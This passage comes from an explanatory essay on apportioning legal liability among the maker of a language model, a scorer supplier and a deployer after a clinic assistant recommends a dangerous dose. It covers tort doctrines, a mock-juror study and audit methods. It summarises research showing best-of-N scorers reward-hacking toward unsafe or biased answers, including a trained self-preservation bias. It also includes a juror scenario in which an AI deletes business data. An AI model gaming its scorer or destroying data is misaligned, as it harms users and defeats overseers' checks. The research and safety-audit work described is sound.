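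A common compromise makes a defendant liable for the whole loss only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold, usually 50% or 51%. With a 51% threshold and S insolvent, the patient could collect only $70,000, because D's 50% share falls just short. If the jury moved one percentage point of fault from G to D, she could collect all $100,000 from D.

Her own conduct can matter even more. Suppose a jury finds her 10% at fault because she didn't mention her kidneys. She would lose $10,000 under comparative negligence and recover nothing under contributory negligence. Some compromise rules bar a claim only when the victim's share of the fault reaches half.

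### Recourse under the EU Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive also imposes joint and several liability. If G or S is based outside the EU, the company that imported its product or its authorized representative in the EU can be liable as well. A court may reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault.

A company that has paid her can seek reimbursement from the others, but the Directive leaves the details to national law and has no formula for their shares. D could therefore end up paying different amounts for the same injury in different EU countries.

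D loses its right of recourse against S, a software supplier, if S was a small enterprise or microenterprise when it put the scorer on the market and D waived that right by contract. EU law generally treats a company as small if it has fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Partner and linked companies count toward these totals, so a large group cannot qualify by putting its scorer in a small subsidiary.

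If D has signed such a waiver, it recovers G's share but not S's, as if S were insolvent. The patient can still sue S for everything, because the waiver only affects what D can recover. But if she sues D, as she probably will, S pays nothing, even though S knows most about how it trained the scorer. The rule may help new companies sell software to large manufacturers, which can afford the risk. But D has only ten employees, and the rule applies even when the company waiving its claim is the smaller of the two.

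### Colorado's division of fault

Colorado's law on automated decisions requires courts to divide fault among developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), replaces the state's 2024 AI law and applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027.

The rule applies only to lawsuits over discrimination under state law that involve a "consequential" decision in an area such as hiring, housing, lending, insurance or health care. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the 2024 law covered AI systems that made such decisions or were a substantial factor in them. The new law covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences those decisions. The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, notes that the act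 creates no new right for individuals to sue. The clinic's patient couldn't use the rule, because her complaint is about a dangerous dose rather than discrimination.

Suppose a Colorado employer buys a screening tool in which a generator writes 16 assessments of each job applicant and a scorer picks the one the employer sees. The act's definition of automated decision-making technology expressly includes rankings and scores. If the tool unlawfully disadvantages older applicants, a court could divide the fault between the employer, as the deployer, and the tool's developers.

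The companies that made the generator and the scorer can be developers too, if they designed or marketed their components for this kind of tool. They are not developers if somebody built the component into the tool without their actual knowledge. This protects a company that publishes a scorer for anyone to download and hears nothing more about it, but it also gives that company a reason not to ask who its users are.

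Developers are liable only for uses that they intended, advertised, documented or agreed to by contract. The act does not create joint and several liability, although it leaves existing rules on it in place. Unless those rules provide it, an applicant who wins could still go without much of the award if the main defendant is bankrupt.

### An experiment with mock jurors

All these rules assume that somebody can divide the fault sensibly, and in the United States that is often a jury. In November 2026 Nguyen and colleagues reported an experiment with 199 people in the United States, recruited online, who acted as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases:

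- Scammers used a voice cloned from online videos to fake a kidnapping.
- A man with kidney problems followed a weight-loss plan that a friend had obtained from an AI system.
- An editor gave an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, and the text leaked.
- An AI system deleted business data from a shared server.

In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI system itself. In the second phase, they learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, so they had to divide all the fault among the other three. In the third phase, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and a calculator showed them the result as they typed.

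Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (about 36%) blamed the AI system at least once. They blamed it much more often in the manuscript and deleted-data cases, which the researchers had written so that the deployer helped cause the harm.

Nguyen and colleagues then looked at the 97 individual judgments that gave the AI system some of the fault, to see who received that share once the system was excluded. In 71 of them (73%), at least part of it went to the victim, the user or both, rather than to the deployer. The researchers call this "blame leakage".

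The 73% figure assumes that the deployer should receive all of the share taken from the AI system. A juror who gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system might instead scale up the first three shares until they add up to 100%. The deployer's share would then rise to about 47%, not 55%, and the judgment would count as leakage even though the juror's view of the people involved had not changed. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for such scaling, leakage remained in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27%. One participant who began with those same numbers ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the deployer and 45% for the user, which scaling cannot explain because the deployer's share fell.

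Both kinds of leakage could hurt the clinic's patient. In the experiment the user and the victim were different people, but she both typed the question and suffered the injury, so any fault that a jury moved from the assistant to "the user" would reduce her own compensation. In the weight-loss case, once the AI system was removed, participants put an average of 64% of the fault on the victim, who had ignored advice to see a doctor. The researchers had written the case to suggest about half. At 64%, he would get no compensation in a state that bars claims by victims who are at least 50% at fault.

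The third phase tested whether jurors change their findings to get the victim more money, and they rarely did. Among judgments made under a rule with a threshold, 10 of 258 moved across it, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group, whose rules had no threshold. Together, the threshold rules made an outcome that favored the victim about 3.9 percentage points more likely, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6. Some of the jurors who crossed the threshold stopped exactly at the point where the payment changed. One lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and repeated the old explanation almost word for word.

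Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and people who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and together cause an indivisible harm. They point out that Nevada and Oregon generally use proportionate liability for negligence but make exceptions for hazardous substances. Their proposal would protect a victim when blame shifts to a user who has no money. They acknowledge that it would not help when blame shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgments.

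The experiment did not distinguish the generator from the selector, or even a model's developer from its deployer. Participants also judged short written cases without hearing lawyers or deliberating with other jurors. The experiment is good evidence that people sometimes blame an AI system and then struggle to reassign that blame, but it does not show how a jury would divide responsibility on the deployer's side among G, S and D.

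### Whether splitting the damages weakens everyone's incentives

A company that pays only part of a loss may take too little care to prevent it. Suppose S could prevent the $100,000 injury by running a test that costs $40,000. The test is worth running, but if S expects its share of the loss to be 30% whatever it does, the test saves S only $30,000, so S skips it.

In the economic model by De Chiara and colleagues, the operator can also pay for a share γ of the harm while the developer pays for the rest. A larger γ makes the operator more careful but gives the developer less reason to invest in accuracy, so the best share depends on whether the operator's care or the developer's investment matters more.

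With the paper's illustrative figures and an accuracy of one half, the compromise works badly. After a favorable recommendation, the operator can expect:

without checking: 3.5 − 2.5γ

with checking: 2.37 − 0.5γ

Checking is the better choice only when γ is above about 0.57. An even split therefore leads to no check, and the developer has half the incentive it would have if it paid the full cost.

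Raising γ to 0.57 makes operators check again but leaves the developer with very little reason to improve accuracy. If a fully liable developer sells to operators who never check, a ten-point gain in accuracy saves it 0.3 in expected damages per use. When operators do check, they catch 80% of the unreliable recommendations and the developer pays for only 43% of the remaining harm, so the same gain saves it about 0.026.

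These results assume a fixed share, but courts that divide negligence damages by fault don't use one. S's failure to run a $40,000 test that would have prevented a $100,000 injury is a reason to raise S's percentage. If S runs the test and is otherwise careful, it may owe nothing. Dividing by fault can therefore give each company a stronger reason to take care than a fixed split would, provided the court can tell who was careful. The problem is greater under strict liability, because a company can owe money however careful it was. Under the EU Directive, the effect would depend largely on whether national courts consider carelessness when one company seeks recourse from another.

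### Contracts that undo the division

Companies can change who pays by contract before anyone gets hurt. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to cover another's damages or legal costs. Suppose D accepted terms from G and S that require it to cover theirs. The court still divides the $100,000 into shares of 20%, 30% and 50%, but D ends up paying all three. G and S then have as little reason to improve their products as if the court had blamed D alone.

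However, an indemnity protects only to the extent that the company giving it can pay. If D cannot pay, G and S must bear whatever they owe the patient, which could be the entire loss under joint and several liability. They would therefore have some reason to care about safety even when a small customer has promised to indemnify them.

Nguyen and colleagues leave the division between developer and deployer mostly to contracts, because both are likely to be corporations that can negotiate. Their example is Microsoft, which built its Bing chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4. D has much less bargaining power if it must accept a large supplier's standard terms or go without the model. This is close to the last of Nissenbaum's barriers, ownership without liability, which Cooper and colleagues still see in online services' disclaimers.

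Some indemnities improve safety. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over material its AI software generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can encourage people to use a product and also commit the developer to improving it. S could similarly agree to cover D's losses whenever S's scorer ranks a dangerous dose first. D cannot easily judge the scorer's quality, but the offer would be some evidence of it, because S would be unlikely to offer those terms for a bad scorer.

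A ban on all indemnities would therefore go too far. Colorado's act voids clauses that shift damages for a company's own part in unlawful discrimination, whether from developer to deployer or from deployer to developer. It makes an exception for developers that supplied the required documentation if a customer used the technology in a way the developer never intended. Companies can still buy insurance. The EU Directive does not ban indemnities between companies that are liable for an injury like the patient's.

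### Legal costs and deep pockets

Suing three companies costs more than suing one. Each will hire lawyers and experts and has an interest in showing that another company's component was at fault. De Chiara and colleagues warn that legal costs could be unreasonably high under a rule that lets operators pass on liability if they prove they checked the AI's advice. Dividing fault among G, S and D would require similar evidence about all three. For a loss like the C$650.88 that Air Canada owed Jake Moffatt, arguing over each company's percentage of fault would cost far more than the claim.

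Joint and several liability spares the victim much of this expense. The patient can sue D alone and collect, and D can decide whether pursuing the others is worth the money. Proportionate liability is harder on her because she has to sue every company whose share she wants. If she leaves out S and the jury still assigns S 30% of the fault, she may lose that 30% of her damages.

The other complaint is that joint and several liability punishes defendants for being rich. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a victim who is 1% at fault for a $100,000 loss bears $1,000 of it and chooses to collect the other $99,000 from a rich defendant that is also 1% at fault. G is probably the richest company in the clinic case and could end up paying for the mistakes of customers it has never heard of. It might respond by refusing to sell to small firms. Nguyen and colleagues accept that their proposal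 could slow innovation by smaller companies, but think the stronger incentive to prevent and insure against harm outweighs this.

Critics also fear that jurors will invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. The experiment offers some reassurance, since participants who learned about joint and several liability were only 0.6 percentage points more likely to assign the deployer any fault, a difference that could easily be chance. But the researchers never told participants which defendants had money, so the experiment did not directly test how jurors treat a rich defendant. Earlier research by Hans, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals, but did not support the simple idea that they do so because companies are rich.

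The law could require a minimum share of fault, such as 20%, before a company could owe the whole loss. This would protect G if it were 1% at fault, but not if it were 20% at fault. The parties would then dispute whether a company met the minimum, and the patient would again bear the risk of insolvency whenever the only company able to pay fell below it. G could reduce that risk for both the patient and itself by selling its model for medical use only to deployers with enough insurance to pay a claim.

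## Which part causes the harm

A court that divides fault among G, S and D needs some idea of how each company's part affected the patient's risk. The table extends the earlier calculation of her risk to a safer generator and a larger batch, again assuming that the draws are independent and the filter catches nothing. A neutral selector is one whose scores are unrelated to danger, so on average its picks are as dangerous as random ones.

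| How the selector ranks dangerous answers | 1% of draws dangerous, N = 16 | 0.5% of draws dangerous, N = 16 | 1% of draws dangerous, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always last | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Neutral | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Always first | 14.9% | 7.7% | 63% |

With the worst selector, halving the rate at which the generator produces dangerous answers roughly halves D's risk, while switching to a neutral selector cuts it by a factor of 15. The number of draws affects her risk only because this selector favors dangerous answers. With a neutral selector, her risk would be the same whether she drew one answer or 10,000.

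Real scorers probably fall between these extremes. Researchers can find out where by keeping the candidates fixed, changing only the scorer, and counting the harmful answers each version returns.

### Two scorers, the same candidates

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) does this for a system built like D's, with a filter followed by a scorer. A user sees a harmful output if the filter lets an unsafe candidate through and the scorer ranks it above every safe one. This can also happen when no safe candidate is left.

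The risk depends on which candidates get the highest scores. Pick any score t. Let a be the chance that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let b be the chance that a draw is unsafe, passes the filter and scores above t. Then:

P(unsafe answer shown) ≥ (1 − a)^N − (1 − a − b)^N

The right-hand side is the chance that no safe candidate scores above t while at least one unsafe candidate does. Whenever that happens, an unsafe candidate wins. There is also an upper limit, because an unsafe candidate cannot win if some safe one scores above t and no unsafe one does:

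P(unsafe answer shown) ≤ 1 − (1 − b)^N + (1 − a − b)^N

Suppose 1% of draws are unsafe answers that score above t, and no safe answer scores that high. Then a is 0 and b is 0.01, and the lower bound matches the worst selector in the table, at 14.9% for 16 draws and 63% for 100. With 500 draws it reaches 99%. If 5% of draws are safe answers that score above t, the lower bound for 16 draws drops to about 6.9%.

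A filter's average accuracy is a poor guide to the risk. Even if only one draw in 10,000 is an unsafe answer that gets past the filter, a scorer that always prefers such answers will return one 90% of the time when the system draws about 23,000 candidates. A chat assistant is unlikely to draw that many, but the same filter would be much less safe in a system that does.

Wachi and colleagues first tried this in a simulation. The filter accepted 40% of candidates, and 2.5% of those were unsafe. The unsafe ones were worse answers, but their scores were five times as noisy, so a few scored extremely well by luck. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192. When they made all the scores equally noisy, that share fell to zero by 32 draws.

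They then tested real language models on 714 prompts from public collections of harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, wrote 256 answers to each prompt. Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, filtered the answers, and a scorer called Beaver ranked those that passed. A separate classifier labeled the returned answers as safe or unsafe.

With only one candidate, there was nothing to rank, and 9.1% of the returned answers were unsafe. When the scorer Beaver ranked 256 candidates, the rate rose to 13.4%. When Wachi and colleagues replaced Beaver with another scorer, Skywork, the rate fell to 6.8%. They kept the same candidates, filter decisions and safety labels, so the change of scorer accounts for the whole difference between 13.4% and 6.8%.

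In about 1.6% of cases, every candidate that passed the filter was unsafe, so neither scorer could have picked a safe one. In the remaining failures, the scorer picked an unsafe candidate even though at least one safe candidate had also passed the filter. This happened 11.7% of the time with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork.

### What a random choice would have done

S could respond to the 13.4% by saying that the generator wrote those answers and the filter accepted them. A random pick from the accepted candidates reflects only the generator and the filter, so the random-choice baseline tests that reply. If the scorer's picks are more harmful than random ones, the ranking has added to the danger, and if they are less harmful, it has reduced it.

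The baseline has to use the same N as the system under test. With more draws, the system finds an acceptable answer to some prompts on which a single draw would have failed the filter, and those prompts may be unusually risky. When Wachi and colleagues tried a different filter, Google's ShieldGemma, it left no answer for 14.2% of prompts at N = 1 but only 1.3% at N = 256. They therefore calculated the random-choice baseline separately at each N. Beaver's rate exceeded that baseline by more as N grew.

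With ShieldGemma and Beaver, the share of unsafe answers rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. At 256 draws, changing the filter changed the share by 1.4 percentage points, and changing the scorer changed it by 6.6. The experiment compared only two filters and two scorers, so it does not show that scorers generally matter more than filters. The researchers had also set ShieldGemma to accept about as many candidates as Llama Guard did, and a much stricter filter might have had a larger effect.

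These rates should not be applied directly to the clinic, where patients ask ordinary questions. The prompts were attempts to get harmful answers, all the candidates came from one small model, and the classifier that judged them makes mistakes. The mathematics also assumes that the system draws candidates independently, then filters and ranks them once. The filter's errors might matter more in an agent that keeps revising its drafts to improve their scores, but Wachi and colleagues did not test such an agent.

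### When every good scorer prefers the harmful answer

Changing the scorer does not always help. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a small language model to respond to prompts containing the words "can you" with either good answers that often mentioned "AI" or poor answers that didn't. The word "AI" was a harmless stand-in for a bias a company would want to avoid.

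Hahm and colleagues then trained a scorer on rankings of the model's own answers. The keyword "AI" appeared in 20% of answers when the model drew only one, and in 60% when the scorer selected the best of 16. The scorer had learned to reward the word itself. When two answers had similar content, it gave the one with "AI" the higher score 76.9% of the time.

Four independent scorers all gave higher scores to answers without the keyword "AI" when the content was similar, yet using them to pick the best of several answers still increased the share that contained it. The model's better answers were the ones that mentioned "AI", so any scorer that rewarded quality tended to pick them.

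Even when the biased answers were only slightly better, their share rose from 11% to 33.2% over the same range. It did not rise when the two kinds of answer were about equally good. Using scorers trained on each model's own answers, Hahm and colleagues also found amplification of nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of particular brands and self-preservation.

Something similar could happen at the clinic. Suppose G's model writes clearly when it gives an exact dose but rambles when it advises caution. S's scorer may then score the exact doses higher because they are better written, even if it does not reward risky advice as such. Replacing the scorer with another good one would not help much. G would have to train its model to give cautious advice clearly.

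Comparing the two experiments suggests a practical test. If several good scorers rank the same candidates and only one favors the harmful answers, the fault is probably in that scorer. If all of them favor the harmful answers, the generator has probably tied the harm to something that good scorers reward. The scorers could also all miss the same harm, for example if none of their raters had medical training, so someone who can recognize a dangerous dose still needs to read the answers.

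Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and bias into their model. It is not known whether ordinary training produces such links, so the experiment shows that a generator can cause this problem, but not how often any company's generator does.

### Safer ways to choose

Several research teams published alternatives to best-of-N in 2026. Most of them make the selector rely less on very high scores. One of these rules could be the reasonable alternative that a design claim often requires, and D could have used it without changing G's model.

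Wachi and colleagues propose choosing at random from the accepted candidates, with better odds for those that score higher. The rule caps this advantage, and in their simulation no candidate could be more than about five times as likely to be picked as in a plain random choice. The rate of unsafe answers stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N, while the rate under best-of-N approached 100%.

The rule performs worse than ordinary best-of-N when the scorer is good, because it sometimes passes over the best answer. With Skywork as the scorer in the language-model test, the rule returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-N. It also cannot remove an unsafe answer that the filter has accepted.

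Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract points from answers that look unusual. They train a small network to predict the scorer's internal representation of typical answers, and treat a large prediction error as a sign that the score is unreliable. On school math problems, accuracy with ordinary best-of-N peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 draws. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 draws was 81.1%. Calculating the penalty takes roughly as much computing power as scoring the answer.

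The results were weaker on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks unlike the math problems Yu and colleagues had used to train the network. Accuracy at 512 draws was 11% with the penalty and 1.7% without it. Ignoring the scorer and choosing the most typical answer did better, at 22.1%. For a clinic, though, a typical answer may not be safe, because a wrong dose that G's model often states would also be typical.

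*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts how cautious the selection rule is for each request. The rule behaves much like best-of-N when very high scores are rare and becomes more conservative when they are common, because the scorer is then more likely to be overrating some answers. Hsu, Lei and Chen argue that a rule that is always cautious can miss the excellent answers that drawing many candidates was meant to find. Sriraman and Block have a simpler rule that needs little extra computation and whose performance provably does not decline as N grows.

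D could also use several scorers. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) combines them with weights fitted to a small sample of answers whose true quality is known. The benefit depends on whether the scorers make different mistakes. In a simplified version of the paper's yes-or-no model, one scorer is right 84% of the time. Four together are right about 98% of the time if their errors are unrelated, but only about 90% if the correlation between their errors is one half. D would have to run every scorer on every candidate and pay someone qualified to check the sample.

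Of these teams, only Wachi and colleagues directly tested whether their rule returned fewer unsafe answers. The others mostly measured correctness or general preference. Their rules are promising candidates for D to test, but a court shouldn't assume that any of them would have protected the patient.

Hahm and colleagues also tried three scorers designed to resist this kind of error, but all three still amplified the bias in best-of-N. When they used the scorers to train the generator instead, two of them limited the bias, but the answers also improved much less.

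### What the legal tests make of these numbers

In *Doull v. Foster*, Laura Doull and members of her family sued a nurse practitioner and a doctor over her treatment. She had blood clots in her lungs and died of complications while the case was pending. The jury found that the nurse practitioner had carelessly failed to diagnose the clots, but that this had not caused Doull's death. A defense expert had testified that an earlier diagnosis would have made no difference. In 2021, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the verdict and made the but-for test the standard for most negligence cases, including those with several alleged causes.

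S could win in the same way if a properly tested scorer would have shown the patient an equally dangerous dose. The court also stressed that a harm can have any number of but-for causes, so G and S cannot avoid liability just by blaming each other.

The patient has to prove that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If the odds are only even, the judge must direct a verdict for the defendant under the cases collected in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a standard jury instruction with notes for judges.

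If her batch contained one dangerous answer and 15 safe ones, a neutral selector would have shown her a safe answer about 94% of the time. If a careful S would have sold a scorer at least that good, S's fault easily meets the but-for test.

The claim against G is closer. If proper safety training would have halved the rate of dangerous answers, the probability that it would have saved her is 50%, and she loses on that evidence alone. If it would have removed nine dangerous answers in ten, the probability is 90% and she wins. The model and the injury are the same in both cases, so the result depends on the expert evidence about how much better a careful company would have done.

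In the experiment by Wachi and colleagues, using Skywork instead of Beaver would have avoided at least 49% of the unsafe answers that Beaver chose. The true share could be higher, because some of Skywork's failures may have been on prompts where Beaver chose a safe answer. A claimant with only the overall failure rates would fall just short of proving causation. She would need to know how Skywork ranked the candidates in her case.

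In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, whether the scorer caused the harm depends on what it is compared with. A random choice would have avoided at least two thirds of the biased answers that the scorer picked from 16 candidates. But a careful supplier wouldn't sell a scorer that chose at random, and the four good scorers also amplified the bias. So a claimant would have trouble proving that greater care by the supplier would have helped, and would have a better case against whoever built the link into the generator.

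A scorer can reduce harm overall and still cause a particular injury. The scorer Skywork returned unsafe answers less often than a single draw did, but for some prompts it probably picked an unsafe answer where a random choice would have given a safe one. A person hurt by such an answer could show that the ranking caused the injury, but would struggle to show that the scorer was defective.

### Causes that are each enough on their own

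California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Conduct qualifies if a reasonable person would think it contributed to the harm and it was more than a remote or trivial factor. This test usually gives the same result as the but-for test. G could not avoid liability merely because dangerous answers were rare, since even a very minor force counts if it actually caused the harm. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), S could not avoid liability merely because G's carelessness was also a substantial factor.

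The but-for test fails when either of two faults alone would have caused the harm. In the standard example, two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so neither was necessary, and both people would escape liability under the test.

Suppose S's scorer ranks the dangerous answer first in D's system, and D also adds a large bonus for short answers, which favors the dangerous answer because it is the shortest. Correcting only the scorer or removing only the bonus would change nothing, because the other would still put that answer on top. Section 27 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts on physical and emotional harm, which Open Casebook reproduces, treats each act as a factual cause in such a case. California's substantial-factor test leads to the same result.

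The Massachusetts court reached its decision partly because it thought the words "substantial factor" confused juries. The phrase could make the test too strict, by suggesting that a cause has to be large, or too lenient, by letting jurors skip whether the conduct made any difference. The court abandoned the phrase even for cases like the two fires, but agreed that these cases, which it called exceedingly rare, need an exception to the but-for test. Such cases may be more common in selection systems, where a scorer, a length bonus and a filter can all favor the same kind of answer.

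A patient who meets any of these tests can still lose if the harm was not foreseeable, or if there was an intervening act of the kind that defeated some of the Buffalo claims.

### Running the case again

If D kept the 16 candidates, an investigator can replay the patient's case with another scorer and see exactly which answer would have replaced the dangerous one. This is the experiment by Wachi and colleagues applied to a single batch, so the investigator doesn't have to rely on average rates. The investigator can try a stricter filter or a different selection rule just as easily.

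Replaying the generator gives less certain results because a new version has to write new answers. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that re-runs an AI agent's recorded task with one step changed. The software can force a different action, edit the information the agent saw, or switch to another model. It runs each changed version many times and reports how often the outcome is bad. Commercial models on shared servers can give different answers to the same input even at settings meant to remove randomness, though a model on a single local machine with a fixed random seed can repeat a run exactly.

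A new batch may also help the patient by luck. Suppose G's model and S's scorer stay the same, with a 1% rate of dangerous answers and the worst possible ranking. A fresh batch of 16 would still give her a safe answer about 85% of the time, so a safe answer does not show that G's model was at fault. The investigator should compare many batches from the original model with many from a repaired one. In this example, the repair would reduce the risk of a dangerous answer from 14.9% to 7.7%.

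One of Shah's methods would be misleading here. It repeats each step without changing the model, and attributes the harm to the last step at which a repeat still changes the outcome. But a scorer normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so repeating that step changes nothing. The method would therefore attribute the harm to the generator's random draw, however bad the scorer was. To test the scorer, the investigator has to replace it.

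*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) simulated a payment system in which software agents lost money either through their own decisions or because messages went missing or arrived late. A method that could test only the agents' decisions attributed all the losses from message faults, $114,383.40 in total, to the agents. Correcting the decisions it identified would have recovered none of that money.

Even testing every part can miss the cause if the investigator repairs only one part at a time. Sharma created 70 cases in which either of two message faults was enough to cause the loss. Repairing one fault at a time identified the cause in none of the cases, but searching for the smallest group of repairs that prevented the loss identified it in all 70. The agents were simple programs that behaved the same way every time, so replaying a case would be less exact with language models.

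The same blind spot could favor whoever pays for the investigation. If D hires an expert who tries different generators and scorers but never changes N or the selection rule, the results cannot implicate D.

When replay is impossible, statistical methods offer weaker evidence. *SETA* (2026) measures how strongly errors in each part of an AI system are associated with failures of the whole, then scales the results so the parts' shares add up to 100%. An association may not be a cause, and the scaling divides all the blame among the listed parts even if something else was responsible. Asking a language model to read the record and name the faulty step is even less reliable. Shah cites a benchmark on which the best such method was right only about 14% of the time.

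### Dividing the risk with Shapley values

Even if an investigator knows what every repair would have achieved, it is not obvious how to turn the results into shares. In the clinic example, replacing the worst selector with a neutral one lowers the risk by 13.9 percentage points, and halving the generator's rate lowers it by 7.1. These add up to 21 points, more than the original risk of 14.9%, because each repair lowers the risk more when the other has not been made.

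Researchers often handle this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Each part's share is the improvement from repairing it, averaged over every possible order of repairs. The shares always add up to the total effect, parts that contribute equally get equal shares, and a part that never makes a difference gets nothing. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) uses this method to divide errors in loan-loss forecasts among three component models.

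For the clinic, there are two possible orders:

- If the selector comes first, the risk falls from 14.9% to 1%, and the generator's repair then lowers it to 0.5%. The selector gets 13.9 points and the generator 0.5.
- If the generator comes first, the risk falls from 14.9% to 7.7%, and the selector's repair then lowers it to 0.5%. The generator gets 7.1 points and the selector 7.2.

Of the total reduction of about 14.4 points, the selector accounts for an average of about 10.5 points (73%) and the generator for about 3.8 (27%).

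These percentages look precise enough to put in a judgment, but they depend on the repairs. In the loan example, each component's forecast has an actual value to compare it with. No such value exists for a scorer or a generator, so somebody has to decide how good each one should have been. The next table uses the same patient, the same 16 draws and the same faulty system, and changes only the repair:

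| Generator's repair | Selector's repair | Generator's share | Selector's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the rate of dangerous answers | Make it neutral | 27% | 73% |
| Halve the rate | Always rank dangerous answers last | 24% | 76% |
| Cut the rate by nine tenths | Make it neutral | 48% | 52% |
| Remove dangerous answers entirely | Make it neutral | 53% | 47% |

G's lawyers would argue for the first or second row, and S's lawyers for the last. The calculation does not show which row is right. Expecting a generator never to give dangerous advice would be unreasonable, but whether a careful company could have cut the rate by half or by 90% depends on the training methods and test results available at the time.

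The shares also depend on how many draws D chooses. With 100 draws instead of 16, the selector's share under the repairs in the first row would be 81% and the generator's 19%, even though neither G nor S had done anything differently.

Neither calculation includes D's choice of N among the repairs. If a careful D would have drawn only four answers, then drawing four is a third repair, alongside a neutral selector and a halved rate. The shares in the 16-draw case are then 47% for the scorer (S), 32% for D's choice of N and 21% for the generator (G). An investigator who left N off the list would have divided D's 32% between G and S.

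Sharma points out that a part's Shapley share can be negative when repairing that part would have increased the loss. In Wachi and colleagues' experiment, Skywork would probably get a negative share if the proposed repair were to replace it with a random choice, because selecting with Skywork returned fewer unsafe answers than a single draw. A court could not make the claimant pay Skywork's maker, but a negative share would be good evidence that Skywork had made the system safer.

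A part may account for a large share of the risk even if its maker was careful. If D had ignored a clear warning from S about medical use, the selector would still account for 73% of the risk in the original calculation, but D would bear most of the fault for that 73%.

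## What an audit can find before anyone is hurt

Investigators can run these experiments before anyone is injured. While the assistant was still in testing, D could have drawn batches of answers to dose questions, changed the scorer and counted the dangerous answers. Whether D would have found the fault depends on which tests it chose, because the usual ones examine only one part of the system.

### Good parts, bad system

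Suppose testers ask G's model the patient's question 10,000 times and get 9,900 safe answers and 100 dangerous ones. D's filter accepts 9,800 of the safe answers and 60 of the dangerous ones, so it classifies 98.4% of the 10,000 answers correctly. The testers then draw random pairs of accepted answers and check how often S's scorer gives the better one the higher score. About 1.2% of those pairs contain one safe answer and one dangerous one. A scorer that got every such pair wrong and every other pair right would still be 98.8% accurate.

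This scorer puts any dangerous answer it receives at the top, even though all three results look reassuring. With 16 draws, the assistant would show the patient a dangerous answer about 9% of the time, and with 256 draws about 79%. A random pick from the accepted answers would be dangerous about 0.6% of the time.

High accuracy on a public benchmark is also an unreliable guide. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used several scorers to label training data for chatbots in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. The scorer with the best results on two standard benchmarks often produced weaker chatbots than much smaller scorers that the researchers had corrected for bias.

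### The combined audit

A better audit tests the parts as D has assembled them. It has seven steps:

1. Sample candidates. D collects questions like the ones patients will ask, sends them to the generator with its own instructions and settings, and saves every answer.
2. Measure how many are harmful. A pharmacist labels the answers without seeing their scores.
3. Measure what the filter lets through. The share of harmful answers among the accepted ones in each batch, averaged over many batches, gives the random-choice baseline.
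4. Compare the scores of harmful and harmless accepted answers, especially near the top.
5. Run the whole system at the N that patients will get, and compare its rate of harmful outputs with the baseline at that N.
6. Swap in another scorer while keeping the candidates fixed.
7. Repeat the audit after any change to the generator, scorer, filter, instructions or N.

Comparing the top scores can predict a failure before D runs a single full batch. Pick a high score t. As in the earlier bounds, a is the chance that one draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and b is the same chance for an unsafe draw. Wachi and colleagues prove that, as long as Na is below 1:

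P(unsafe answer shown) ≥ (1 − Na)(1 − e^(−Nb))

Na is the average number of such safe answers in a batch, and Nb is the average number of such unsafe answers. The warning sign is an Nb near 1 while Na is still small.

Suppose that, with a less extreme scorer than the last one, 40 dangerous answers and 5 safe ones out of 10,000 pass the filter and score above 9. With 16 draws, the expected number of these dangerous answers (Nb) is 0.064 and of these safe ones (Na) is 0.008, so the assistant will show a dangerous answer at least 6% of the time. With 256 draws, Nb is about 1.02 and Na about 0.13, and the assistant will show a dangerous answer at least 56% of the time. Testers who choose the cutoff t after looking at the scores should confirm the result on a fresh sample, because the cutoff they picked may look bad only by chance.

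This also makes the labeling manageable, because the pharmacist can read the 45 accepted answers that score above 9 and a random sample of a few hundred others, instead of all 10,000.

The auditor's labels have to be independent of the filter. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows why in a study of robots, where the candidates are possible movements. One rule kept only the movements that a verifier predicted to be safe, then picked the one with the highest task score. It never chose a movement the verifier had flagged, but as the number of candidates grew, it chose more unsafe movements that the verifier had missed. No rule based on the verifier's predictions could have caught them.

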